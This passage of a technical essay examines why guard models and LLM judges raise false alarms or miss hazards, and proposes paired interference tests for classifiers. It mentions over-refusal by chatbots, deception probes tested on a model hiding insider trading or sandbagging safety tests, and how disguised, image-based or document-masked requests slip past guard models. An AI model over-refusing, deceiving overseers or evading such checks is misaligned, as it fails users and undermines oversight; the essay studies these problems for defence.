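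Granite's increase from 2 sentences to 12 is unlikely to be chance, but the other increases rest on very few sentences. Qwen3Guard's 3.54% is 4 sentences out of 113, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4% to 8.7%. A model that flags none of the 113 sentences could still have a true rate of up to about 3%. Lek and colleagues say that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard also become more defensive as triggers accumulate. This is plausible because most of the models move in the same direction, but each model's results alone are weak evidence for it.

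Sentences with three trigger words also differ from those with one in other ways, because the language model wrote each sentence from scratch. Fitting three attack-related words into one sentence may make it longer or stranger. NotInject therefore can't show how much of Granite's increase comes from the number of trigger words alone.

The much lower rates in 2026 don't show that prompt injection detectors have improved, either. The classifiers tested in 2024 were mostly built to catch prompt injection, whereas the eight in the table mainly detect harmful content such as violence or hate speech. A prompt injection detector can easily learn to rely on the word "ignore", which has no special importance for detecting harmful content. Llama Guard 3, a harmful-content classifier, already did well on NotInject in 2024, when the specialised open-source detectors did badly.

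Unlike the other models, LLaDA-Guard, which Lek and colleagues built, estimates how likely the text would be if it were safe and if it were unsafe, then compares the two. Every word affects this comparison, so a single alarming phrase should have less influence. LLaDA-Guard's false-positive rate of zero on NotInject is consistent with this, but ShieldGemma, which has an ordinary design, also scored zero. LLaDA-Guard still flagged 12% of PHTest's harmless prompts, more than twice as many as Llama Guard 3.

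### Group names and dialect

Before guard models existed, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) found a particularly damaging shortcut in a classifier that scored comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages for toxicity (*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*). In the training data, "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, because people often used it as an insult. The classifier learned to treat the word as a sign of toxicity and gave high scores to harmless statements in which people described themselves as gay.

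They corrected for this by adding harmless Wikipedia text that contained the affected words, which reduced the bias with little effect on overall accuracy. In the example with "kill", about 80 more harmless examples containing the word would reduce its contribution to almost nothing. But threats recognisable mainly from the word "kill" would also score lower, unless the classifier learned to use the rest of the sentence.

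Li and Liu used much the same remedy for prompt injection. They took the vocabulary entries that their detector wrongly flagged, had a language model write 1,000 harmless examples around them, and retrained the detector. The retrained detector averaged over 83% accuracy across attacks, ordinary harmless inputs and NotInject. However, they generated the new training examples with the same language model and instructions as the sentences in NotInject. Although the test sentences were not in the training data, very similar ones were, so the detector's success on NotInject may overstate how well it handles trigger words in real messages.

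Adding harmless examples works only if people label them correctly. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined several widely used data sets of tweets and found that labellers were more likely to rate a tweet as toxic if it contained features of African American English. Classifiers trained on these labels learned the same association and were up to twice as likely to label a tweet as offensive if it was in this dialect. More examples from the same labellers would have reinforced the error. Labellers marked fewer tweets as offensive when Sap and colleagues told them which dialect a tweet was likely to be in.

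False positives caused by group names and those caused by dialect need different tests and different remedies. For group names, a developer can compare a classifier's scores on sentences that are identical except for the name. Dialect is harder to test because a person has to judge whether two versions of a sentence mean the same thing, and that judgement can contain the bias the developer is trying to find.

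Newer systems also have these biases. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five commercial content moderation services. The services often relied on group terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too many reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, and too much counter-speech, which quotes or answers hateful remarks to oppose them. They also missed hate speech written in coded language. A classifier that relies on group terms will make both mistakes, because those terms can appear in friendly messages and be absent from hostile ones.

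For guard models, an overall XSTest result can hide this bias. Only 25 of the 250 harmless questions concern nonsensical discrimination against real groups. LR-Guard's ten false alarms could be spread evenly across the ten question types, or they could all fall on those 25 questions, in which case the false-alarm rate for people asking about a social group would be 40%.

Classifiers still seem to have difficulty with stereotypes and discrimination. On the WildGuardMix data set, this was the lowest-scoring of 14 categories for both ARBITER and LR-Guard. But the scores combine false alarms with misses, so they don't show which error was responsible. The developers have already run XSTest, so they could partly answer this by publishing its results by question type.

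### Legitimate work near a hazard

People who work in medicine, biology or security often use alarming words literally. A nurse who asks how much paracetamol is fatal is asking the same question a poisoner would, but wants to recognise an overdose. Professional questions also tend to contain several such words. Anthropic took an extreme approach to this overlap between professional and harmful questions when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked.

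Better training can teach a classifier what "kill" means in a question about software, but it helps less when the harmless and the hazardous request mean the same thing. Cui and colleagues quote an example from OpenAI in which the owner of a small shop asks about popular shoplifting methods to look out for. OpenAI expects its models to answer. A thief could ask for the same information, and the main difference is the claim to own a shop, which anyone can type. Accepting that claim can cause a classifier to miss a hazard, while ignoring it will produce false alarms.

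Cui and colleagues built OR-Bench to collect many prompts from this border region. They used an open language model with few safety restrictions to write 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories. The model then rewrote each prompt into five versions that should be harmless but might still provoke a refusal. At first it made superficial changes, such as moving a car theft into a film or adding the word "legal", so the team prohibited these and gave the model five good examples to imitate. For instance, a question about killing a person could become a request to describe how to make a realistic prop knife for a play.

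Three other language models then judged whether each prompt was harmless, and Cui and colleagues kept those that a majority accepted. Even these judges reacted to keywords and rejected some prompts that could have been answered safely. To recover those prompts, the researchers had an unrestricted model answer the rejected ones and had the judges assess the answers instead. The finished benchmark has 80,000 prompts, plus a hard subset of about 1,000 that at least three of the leading models had refused.

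Some of the prompts labeled "harmless" are harmful. In a comparison with expert labels, the judges accepted 16% of the harmful prompts and rejected 4% of the safe ones. If 10% of the prompts were harmful before filtering, the judges would accept 864 safe prompts and 16 harmful ones out of every 1,000, so 1.8% of the benchmark would be harmful. Cui and colleagues say the share before filtering was below 10%, which would make that percentage smaller.

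The 1.8% estimate doesn't apply to the hard subset. Models are more likely to refuse prompts that are actually harmful, so choosing prompts that several models refused also favours mislabelled ones. If a harmful prompt were ten times as likely as a harmless one to get into the subset, the share of mislabelled prompts would rise from 1.8% to about 16%. Without rechecking the labels, someone using the subset to measure false alarms would count many correct flags as mistakes.

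The main published results from OR-Bench concern refusals by older chatbots, such as Anthropic's Claude 2.1, which refused 73% of the 80,000 prompts. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings). Models with wide safety margins would produce this pattern, but so would models that react to the same words in both kinds of prompt, so the correlation doesn't show which explanation is right.

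### Quoted hazards and text about deception

A classifier also has to distinguish asking for something dangerous from mentioning it. A moderator may paste in a threat to report it, a student may ask a chatbot to translate a terrorist's manifesto for a history essay, and a programming agent may read a description of malware while fixing a security problem. Each input contains hazardous words, but whether it belongs to the target depends on what the user wants done with them.

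Lek and colleagues measured a related error in guard models that check a chatbot's replies. They attached each harmless reply to two prompts, one safe and one unsafe, and asked eight guard models to classify only the reply. The verdict shouldn't have changed, because the reply was the same both times. Across 250 pairs, Qwen3Guard flagged the reply 42 percentage points more often after the unsafe prompt. The increase was 31 points for WildGuard, 21 for Llama Guard 3, 13 for Llama Guard 4 and 6 for LLaDA-Guard.

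The increase was almost zero for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard. Both have separate instructions for judging prompts and judging replies, so it is clearer which text they should classify. Part of the problem therefore lies in how a developer presents the input, and fixing that part may not require new training data. Lek and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard in its strict mode, which treats "controversial" content as unsafe. This may have made Qwen3Guard's increase larger.

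This error also affects safety research, because researchers use guard models to grade chatbots. A chatbot may get a bad grade for a safe response because the request was dangerous. If researchers then train the chatbot to improve its grade, they may make it needlessly cautious.

Probes can similarly confuse a subject with an action. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Some researchers hope to use probes to detect when a model is deceiving its users. But a model's activations may also represent deception when the model is honestly summarising a fraud trial or explaining how a magic trick works.

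In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. One of their two training sets contrasted the model's activations when it was told to be honest with its activations when it was told to be deceptive. They tested the probes on more realistic cases, such as the model hiding insider trading from its managers or deliberately doing badly on a safety test.

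The probes separated honest from deceptive responses well. A deceptive response scored higher than an honest one 96% to 99.9% of the time, depending on the test. With the threshold set to flag 1% of responses in ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

However, the ordinary conversations had nothing to do with deception. The 1% is therefore a false-alarm rate for requests such as recipes and travel advice, and the rate for honest text about lying could be much higher. One reason to suspect this is that, in the training set with contrasting instructions, the deceptive examples differ from the honest ones in two ways: the model is trying to mislead, and its instructions mention deception. A probe can use either difference to separate the examples, just as a text classifier can use the word "kill" to separate threats from other messages.

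Honest and deceptive responses to the same scenario are a better comparison, because both involve the subject of deception. The probes' high scores on such tests suggest that they detect more than the topic. But these scores measure how well a probe ranks deceptive responses above honest ones. A probe can rank them very well and still flag every honest response, if all the responses are above the threshold chosen on ordinary conversations.

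Measuring these false alarms also requires examples that are known to be honest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A false statement may be a mistake or part of a role the user asked the model to play. An honest summary of a fraud trial is easier to label, since a person can check it against the court record. Such summaries would be a good place to start measuring how often deception probes react to the subject alone.

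## Why hazards go undetected

The shortcuts that cause false alarms also cause missed hazards. A classifier that relies on the word "kill" will have trouble recognising threats that don't contain it. Other hazards go undetected because the written policy leaves them out or because the classifier never receives the text that would reveal them.

### Four causes

None of the examples in this table contains an openly dangerous request, apart from the threat in the third row.

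| Cause | Example | Kind of miss | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard lies outside the written target | A marketplace's classifier covers threats, hate speech and sexual content. A seller asks the chatbot for an advert for a child's car seat that the manufacturer has recalled. | Coverage gap | Change the policy |
| The hazard comes in an unfamiliar language, format or specialist field | A classifier for dangerous medical advice passes a reply that reads "methotrexate 10 mg od". | False negative | Train on more examples of that form |
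| Harmless content masks the hazard | A classifier flags a threatening sentence alone but passes the politely worded council transcript that contains it. | False negative | Score parts of the input separately |
| The hazard emerges over several messages | A customer orders a latte, later mentions a dairy allergy, and then confirms the order. | Either | Score the whole conversation |

In British prescribing shorthand, "od" means once a day. People take methotrexate for arthritis once a week, and daily doses can kill them. The policy covers this reply, so the classifier made an error. The car seat advert is different because "harmless" is the correct label for it under the marketplace's policy, so more training under that policy would only reinforce the miss.

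The latte order can be either a coverage gap or a false negative. If the developer built the classifier to score one message at a time, the miss is a coverage gap because no single message contains the hazard, just as OpenAI's text-only harassment categories can't score the screenshot. If the classifier receives the whole conversation and still passes the order, the miss is a false negative.

### Fourteen guard models compared

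Published miss rates usually mix these causes. Harsh and colleagues ran 14 open guard models on 79,331 English samples from four public collections. RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text, supplied 85% of the samples, including all the safe ones. Another 11,553 came from the hand-labelled BeaverTails, and the remaining 257 came from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two sets of harmful requests.

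Qwen Guard had the best recall, 83.97%. The table shows eight of the models, with false-alarm rates derived from the published results:

| Guard model | Parameters | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 4 billion | 84% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety | 8 billion | 77% | 31% |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 74% | 33% |
| Granite Guardian | 8 billion | 69% | 25% |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 45% | 12% |
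| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 33% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 20 billion | 25% | 7% |
| MetaHateBERT | 110 million | 16% | 10% |

The two largest models, Meta's Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, missed 67% and 75% of the unsafe samples. Harsh and colleagues report a slightly positive correlation between size and performance (0.21), although they describe it as inverse. With only 14 models, it is indistinguishable from zero. The models also differ in training data, policy and threshold, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

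Harsh and colleagues suggest that developers may have set the larger models' thresholds to avoid false alarms, but that can't be the whole explanation. If Qwen Guard's "controversial" verdicts count as safe, its false-alarm rate drops to about 7%, the same as GPT-OSS Safeguard's. It still catches 47% of the unsafe samples, nearly twice as many as GPT-OSS Safeguard.

Some of the misses are coverage gaps, where the classifier wasn't designed to detect the hazard. MetaHateBERT detects only hate speech, so passing 96% of the violent samples was not an error, but it also wrongly passed 80% of the hate speech. Llama Guard 4 missed 88% of the profanity, which isn't on Meta's list of 14 hazards for the model. It also missed 67% of the hate speech, which is on the list.

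Llama Guard missed 19% of hazards in explicit categories and 83% in implicit ones, which Harsh and colleagues take as a sign of keyword matching. Judging from the averages, the implicit categories are harassment, threats and profanity. But keyword matching ought to work well on profanity, which was Llama Guard's worst category. A policy that doesn't cover swearing explains that result better.

The benchmark's labels are also a problem. For RealToxicityPrompts, they come from Google's Perspective API, which is itself a classifier, and a sample counts as unsafe if it scores above 0.5. RealToxicityPrompts supplies 73% of the unsafe samples, so recall on the benchmark largely measures agreement with Perspective. Qwen Guard's recall would be 71% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 92% with a cutoff of 0.7.

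The Perspective score also averages the scores for each text's opening and continuation, whereas Harsh and colleagues say they tested the guard models only on prompts. If the models were given only the openings, some of the hazards counted as missed were in text the models did not receive.

### Whether recall is the critical metric

Harsh and colleagues rank the models by recall, which they call the critical metric because a missed hazard is riskier than a false alarm. That difference in risk is a reason to accept more false alarms, but they still need to be counted, because a classifier that flags everything has a recall of 100%.

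Qwen Guard and Nemotron Safety are the top two models. In 10,000 requests of which 100 are hazardous, Qwen Guard would catch about 84 hazards and Nemotron about 77. Qwen Guard would also flag about 4,560 harmless requests, compared with Nemotron's 3,090. It would therefore raise about 220 more false alarms for each extra hazard it catches.

Under the cost rule, Qwen Guard is the better choice only if a miss does more than 220 times as much harm as a false alarm. That's plausible for weapon instructions but hard to believe for profanity, which is one of the benchmark's eight categories. The ratio would differ in ordinary traffic. A more useful ranking would compare recall at the same false-alarm rate, separately for each kind of hazard.

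### English and other languages

All of those samples were in English. For *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) machine-translated 600 English prompts and replies from existing safety tests into seven languages spoken in Southeast Asia. Annotators fluent in English and the target language corrected the translations, so the content is nearly the same in every language.

The researchers measured performance with AUPRC, a score from 0 to 100 that summarises precision and recall across all thresholds. On prompts, the average score was 5.7 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard lost 3.5 points, Llama Guard 4 lost 8, and OpenAI's moderation service lost almost 10. The models did worst in Tamil and Burmese.

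A modest fall in AUPRC can hide a much larger rise in missed hazards at the threshold a developer uses. *SEA-Guard* (2026) reports false-alarm rates and F1 scores, which combine precision and recall at one threshold. In Burmese, the smallest ShieldGemma model had a false-alarm rate of zero but an F1 score of only 3.1 out of 100. Together, these figures imply that it caught fewer than 2% of the hazards. In English, it caught at least 27%.

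The larger Llama Guard 3 model had a false-alarm rate of 7.4% in both English and Burmese, but its F1 score fell from 79.5 in English to 56.6 in Burmese, so the whole difference comes from missed hazards. On a measure that covers all thresholds, the smaller version scored 82.8 in English and 45.1 in Burmese, so changing the threshold wouldn't close the gap.

African languages have even less text available for training. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) started from questions that experts in six African countries had written about health, law, religion and other sensitive subjects. GPT-5 turned each question into a policy. Other language models then wrote conversations in which a chatbot followed or broke the policy, and Google Translate put the results into ten African languages.

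The table gives F1 scores for the eight guard models they tested:

| Guard model | Everything in English | African-language conversation, English policy | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3Guard | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
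| GPT-OSS Safeguard, 20 billion | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard, 120 billion | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |

Every model except PolyGuard got worse, and PolyGuard started from a low score. DynaGuard and the GPT-OSS Safeguard models accept a policy with each request, while the other five apply a fixed policy. A model with a fixed policy has no access to the rules that *UbuntuGuard* tests, so many of the errors behind the low English scores of NeMoGuard and Llama Guard 3 are probably coverage gaps.

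The largest model lost about 14 points when the conversation was in an African language and another 30 when the policy was too. Most of the loss therefore came from translating the policy, and a developer could avoid that part by keeping the policy in English. This wouldn't help every model, since DynaGuard did better with the translated policy.

Translation errors may account for part of the fall. Abdullahi and colleagues discarded translations that scored badly on an automatic check, but native speakers reviewed only 20 samples in each of four languages. The number of test entries also varied widely between languages. Nyanja had the highest error rate in the fully translated test, 44% on only 39 entries, compared with 24% on 435 entries for Swahili.

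A shortage of training data is the most likely cause of the language gap. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) audited 20 safety data sets for Hausa, Swahili and French, and found that most of the problems it measured were worse for languages with fewer resources. More data is the obvious remedy, though data in some languages evidently doesn't remove the need for data in others. *CultureGuard* (2025) describes a guard model trained on 386,661 samples in nine languages, and reports a 31% improvement over its English predecessor on multilingual tests. The training data included no African languages, and in *UbuntuGuard* the model lost 20 points in those languages.

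### Hazards that depend on the country

Some missed hazards that look like language problems result from gaps in the classifier's policy. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *BabelSafe* that most guard models use general lists of harms that leave out rules specific to a country or region. They extracted rules from 17 regulatory documents in 13 jurisdictions and built test cases from them. If a classifier's policy doesn't include a local rule, translating more training data won't teach it the rule. Their larger guard model accepts written rules along with the input, so a developer can add missing rules without retraining it.

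Tasawong and colleagues tested local knowledge directly by listing things that people should not do in each Southeast Asian country, then writing requests for content that encouraged them or presented them as acceptable. AUPRC was about 36 points lower on these prompts than on prompts taken from existing safety tests. Prompts that mentioned local places, festivals or public figures but were clearly safe or clearly harmful caused no such drop. The drop was almost the same in English, so the language of the prompts can't explain it.

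The drop in AUPRC on these prompts overstates the loss of skill, however, because AUPRC tends to be lower when hazards are a smaller share of the samples. Annotators disagreed on many of these prompts, such as criticism of Thailand's royal family, and Tasawong and colleagues counted those as safe. For replies, they counted the disputed cases as harmful, and AUPRC fell by 21 points.

Telling a model to consider local norms helped only when the model had already learned them. With the instruction, a model trained on large amounts of Southeast Asian text gained 7.3 points on the prompts in local languages, while Llama 3.3 lost 2.7 and GPT-4o lost 1.5. If a model has not learned a culture's norms, a developer would probably have to write out the rules.

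### Harmless text around a hazard

Many chatbots look up documents related to a question and attach them to it before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A guard model that checks the question and documents together has to find any hazard among pages of harmless text. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on five models: three versions of Llama Guard and two general-purpose OpenAI models instructed to act as guard models.

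In one study, each model judged 6,795 harmful questions from public tests twice, once with the question alone and once with five Wikipedia passages added. The verdict changed in 11% of cases on average, with a range of 3% to 24% across models. Of these changes, 72% were from right to wrong. Those errors are cases of masking, because the question stayed the same.

When the models judged chatbot replies, the verdict changed in 8% of cases. Of 150 such changes checked by hand, 64% were for the worse.

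It was unclear from the council transcript whether length or something else lowered the score. Here, length seems to matter little, because one passage had most of the effect of ten. Giving the OpenAI models more time to reason, or telling the guard models about the attached documents, helped only marginally. Checking the question before attaching the documents would avoid the problem for questions, but the documents would still need their own check.

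A classifier can miss a hazard for reasons unrelated to the harmless text next to it. Tasawong and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 misclassified over 99% of the pairs in which a harmless prompt had received a harmful reply. The results barely changed when they showed the model only the reply, so separating these replies from their prompts wouldn't help.

### Wording that changes an LLM judge's verdict

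Masking also affects LLM judges, which are language models that grade other models' outputs. Chatbots often begin refusals of dangerous requests with an apology, so a judge can learn to treat an apology as a sign of safety and overlook harmful content that follows it.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges from five model families. Safety annotators wrote 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexual content and child sexual abuse material, and the researchers collected 4,606 replies from chatbots. They then altered the replies without changing the substance, by adding an opening apology, an invented source or a closing offer of further help, or by paraphrasing them at greater length. They also swapped the order in which the judge saw two replies.

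In the first test, the judge compared each reply with an altered copy of it, so the right answer was always a tie. The score was the percentage of comparisons the altered version won minus the percentage it lost. The second test was closer to ordinary use. The judge compared replies from two different chatbots, and the researchers measured how much one chatbot's win rate changed when they altered its replies.

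| Change | Identical content: range of scores across judges | Two chatbots: change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Opening apology | −49 to +97 | −8 to +15 |
| Order of the replies (plus favours the first) | −36 to +64 | −29 to +18 |
| Invented source | −48 to +2 | −8 to 0 |
| Longer paraphrase | −25 to +8 | −2 to 0 |
| Offer of further help | −17 to +10 | −1 to +2 |

The +97 came from GPT-4 Turbo, which almost always rated the apologetic copy as safer. Nine of the 11 judges favored that copy by at least 39 points. Command R favored the other copy, and Command R Plus, from the same family, was almost unaffected. In the second test, an apology changed GPT-4 Turbo's results by 15 points. Repeating the evaluation without changes shifted them by only 0.5 points, so the effect isn't noise.

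The judges chose the safer of two replies and did not decide whether either was harmful, so these figures aren't miss rates. An apology could plausibly change a verdict from "harmful" to "harmless" when a judge grades one reply at a time, but Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant didn't test that. The judges date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may react differently.

The usual check on a judge, agreement with human raters, doesn't reveal whether it relies on superficial features. If most safe replies in the test set contain an apology, a judge that labels replies safe because they contain one will agree with the raters. In the study, the judges that agreed more with human raters were not consistently the ones unaffected by superficial changes.

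Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant got better results from a majority vote of three judges, chosen partly for their opposing biases, but the vote was still sensitive to apologies and to order. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) took the more expensive step of also having people annotate the replies, and used the human verdict when it differed from the judge's. It concludes that subtle harms still need human review.

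### Hazards spread over a conversation

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared an LLM judge with human reviewers on a chatbot that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Simulated customers held conversations of five to nine messages with the chatbot in English or Mandarin. The judge scored each conversation on how well the chatbot understood the customer's intent, matched the brand's tone and personalised the service. A separate automatic gate gave the final pass or fail.

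Reviewers who read the transcripts from one batch found nine recurring problems, of which the gate had caught two. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval for the share caught runs from 6% to 55%. In a batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the gate failed none of the conversations. No statistical correction can fix that count of zero. Most of the defects concerned service quality, and only two of the 30 recurring problems found across the study were about safety.

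In one scenario, which resembles the latte order, a customer asks what is in the cart, then mentions a dairy allergy and tells the chatbot to confirm the order anyway. A safe chatbot would check the cart for dairy first. To tell whether the chatbot did this, a judge has to compare the allergy with an earlier message and with the order that follows. The judge had no safety category, and it classified this type of conversation under brand tone.

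The judge appears, from its written notes, to have been able to follow a conversation. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected fault in 125. Of those notes, 114 described problems with the cart or with confirming an order, and the judge scored 113 of them as faults of tone. None affected the gate, which fails a conversation only if the chatbot crashes, gives no response or breaks a fixed rule. These misses are mostly coverage gaps, so using a better language model as the judge would not have changed the results.

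Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing categories and letting them trigger the gate. That would probably catch more defects, but many of the judge's notes may be wrong. Two annotators who read 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output together found defects in 16, or 20%, while the judge wrote notes on 57% of the conversations it reviewed. Each annotator overlooked some defects, so the true share may be higher. If it is about 20%, a gate that acted on every note would stop nearly two sound conversations for each faulty one.

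## Testing one suspected kind of input at a time

Human reviewers found the coffee chatbot's defects by reading transcripts. Reviewers can also come to suspect from reading that a classifier reacts to something harmless, such as Latin names, but they can rarely confirm it this way because real inputs differ in so many ways. CLSI has published instructions for the same problem in laboratories since 1986, in its interference guideline, EP07. Two of the guideline's experiments also apply to classifiers. A paired-difference test compares samples with and without a suspect substance, and a dose-response test varies the amount of the substance.

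### Separating the classifier from the chatbot

Before running either test, a developer needs results that come from the classifier alone. Zhang and colleagues show in *0%, 45%, or 99%* how misleading the combined results of a classifier and model can be. They put WildGuard in front of two open models that accept text and images, and sent 100 harmful requests in each condition. They counted WildGuard's blocks by searching for its fixed refusal sentence, and used an LLM judge to identify the models' own refusals.

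| What WildGuard read | WildGuard's blocks | Models' own refusals | WildGuard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| A disguised request, as sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The 0% reflects a coverage gap, because WildGuard accepts only text. In a related test, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 blocked none of 100 harmful requests in images and none of 200 harmless ones, so their lack of false alarms on images doesn't show that they can tell the two apart. A tester who looked only at a chatbot's replies could easily have missed the gap. One chatbot refused 91 of the 100 harmful requests with a text-only guard model in place, and all 100 with a guard model that reads images. The text-only guard model caused none of those refusals, while the image-reading one caused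 99.

The 41–45% comes from the realistic condition, in which WildGuard read what the chatbot received. The researchers got the 99% by deliberately making a testing error. They gave WildGuard the plain request, which no classifier in use would have, and gave the chatbot the disguised one. This mistake is easy to make by accident because one widely used test collection stores both versions side by side without marking which is which. Zhang and colleagues checked the code of several other test systems for the same problem but found no published results inflated by it.

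WildGuard's share of the refusals doesn't measure how much harm it prevented, because the models would have refused some of the blocked requests anyway. Compared with using no guard model, WildGuard reduced the share of requests that got a harmful answer by 9 to 20 percentage points in the realistic condition. The apparent reduction was 38 to 59 points with the plain requests.

For an interference test, the developer should therefore send inputs straight to the classifier and record its scores. The inputs need to have the same form as in actual use, including any conversation history or attached documents. An outside tester who can access only the finished product has to rely on signs such as Anthropic's "refusal" marker.

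### Building matched pairs

Suppose a food company runs a chatbot with a biology classifier, and the developer suspects that Latin names of microbes trigger the classifier. The developer could test a matched pair of questions, such as "Which cheeses contain blue mould?" and "Which cheeses contain *Penicillium roqueforti*?" Both questions are harmless, and only the name differs.

The developer should decide before testing how large a change would matter. In clinical chemistry, according to ANSI, the US standards institute, interference means a "medically significant difference" in the result. Ai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Application of the latest CLSI EP guidelines in light-initiated chemiluminescent assay*, set their limit for a testosterone test at 15%. They measured samples with high and low testosterone five times each, with and without each suspect substance. Haemoglobin raised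 the results by about 13%, which was within the limit. Bilirubin, a yellow pigment in blood, raised them by 24% in the high-testosterone sample and 36% in the low-testosterone one.

Laboratories repeat measurements because random variation can hide a small effect. *Cross-interference of hemolysis, icterus and lipemia* gives EP07's rule of at least five repeats when the allowable difference is more than twice the random variation. Many classifiers always return the same score for the same input, so repeating the measurement adds nothing, but guard models that generate their verdicts with some randomness do need repeats.

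Adding a substance to a blood sample also dilutes the blood. Westgard, which publishes training material for laboratories, therefore recommends diluting the comparison sample with pure solvent. Demos, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Analytical validation of an ultrasensitive multiplexed immunoassay for blood-based biomarkers*, used this control when they tested 15 common substances. They dissolved each substance in a solvent and added the same volume of solvent alone to the comparison samples.

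Editing text can also change more than the feature being tested. "*Penicillium roqueforti*" is longer and rarer than "blue mould", and the classifier might react to any unfamiliar Latin. To check, the developer could change "sheep's milk" to "milk from *Ovis aries*" in another set of questions. If that edit raises just as many flags, the names of microbes are not the cause.

### Counting the changed verdicts

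Suppose the developer writes 400 harmless pairs and decides that a rise of 2 percentage points in the false-alarm rate would matter. The invented results are:

| | Flagged with the common name | Not flagged with the common name |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged with the Latin name** | 6 | 28 |
| **Not flagged with the Latin name** | 4 | 362 |

The classifier flagged 34 questions with Latin names (8.5%) and 10 with common names (2.5%), a difference of 6 points. Only the 32 pairs with changed verdicts contribute to that difference. If b pairs changed in one direction and c in the other, out of n pairs, the 95% interval is approximately

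(b − c) ÷ n ± 1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n] ÷ n

With b = 28, c = 4 and n = 400, the interval runs from about 3.3 to 8.7 points. The whole interval is above the 2-point limit, so Latin names count as an interferent for this classifier.

McNemar's test asks whether the changes could be chance. If the names made no difference, the 32 changed verdicts should split about evenly between the two directions. The test statistic is

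(b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = 24² ÷ 32 = 18

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. A split at least as uneven as 28 to 4 would happen by chance about once in 50,000 tests.

Treating the two versions as separate samples would widen the interval only slightly here, to between 2.9 and 9.1 points. If the classifier had also flagged both versions in 100 more of the pairs, the difference would still be 6 points and the paired interval would stay the same. But the unpaired interval would run from −0.4 to 12.4, so it would no longer distinguish the effect from zero. Pairing is most useful when the classifier already flags many of the questions for other reasons.

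Small tests are rarely conclusive. With 40 pairs, the developer would expect about three changed verdicts, and even if all three went the same way, the exact version of McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.25. Even with no changes in the other direction, it takes six changes in one direction to get below 0.05. If the developer tests 100 features that have no effect, up to about five will look significant by chance, so the developer should retest any apparent interferents on new pairs.

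How serious a 6-point effect is depends on how often the feature occurs. If 1% of the chatbot's traffic contains Latin names of microbes, the effect adds false alarms on 0.06% of all requests. That is more than the 0.05% of production traffic that Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ system flagged for any reason.

### Varying the amount

After bilirubin failed the paired test, Ai and colleagues mixed the sample containing it with an untreated one in different proportions to estimate the concentration at which the error reached 15%. Joining the measured points gave limits of 0.157 milligrams per millilitre for the high-testosterone sample and 0.166 for the low one. Fitting a straight line gave 0.137 and 0.167. They chose 0.157 and called joining the points the more conservative method, although the straight line had given the lowest limit. It's better to choose the method of analysis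 before seeing the results.

For text, the developer could write a question that lists five food microbes, then make versions that use Latin names for zero to five of them. Replacing names keeps the question's content the same, whereas adding microbes or writing a new sentence each time, as in NotInject, changes it.

The developer should look at scores as well as flags. Suppose a question starts with a score of 1%, each Latin name multiplies the odds by four, and the threshold is 50%:

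| Latin names | Score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | No |
| 1 | 4% | No |
| 2 | 14% | No |
| 3 | 39% | No |
| 4 | 72% | Yes |
| 5 | 91% | Yes |

A test with one Latin name per question would find no extra flags, even though the name quadrupled the odds. A steady rise like this also makes it more likely that the names themselves cause it, because an unrelated difference between two versions probably wouldn't grow with each name.

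Not every interferent behaves this way. In the study of guard models that read attached documents, adding one harmless passage had most of the effect of adding ten. Even one document can change the result, so a response that stays flat across all amounts above zero doesn't rule out interference.

### Repeating the test with real hazards

The same feature can cause false alarms, missed hazards, or both. Similarly, some substances lower a laboratory reading, so laboratories test suspect substances in samples that contain what they are measuring. For example, *Negative interferences by calcium dobesilate in the detection of five serum analytes* describes testing a drug at seven concentrations for its effect on cholesterol and other blood measurements.

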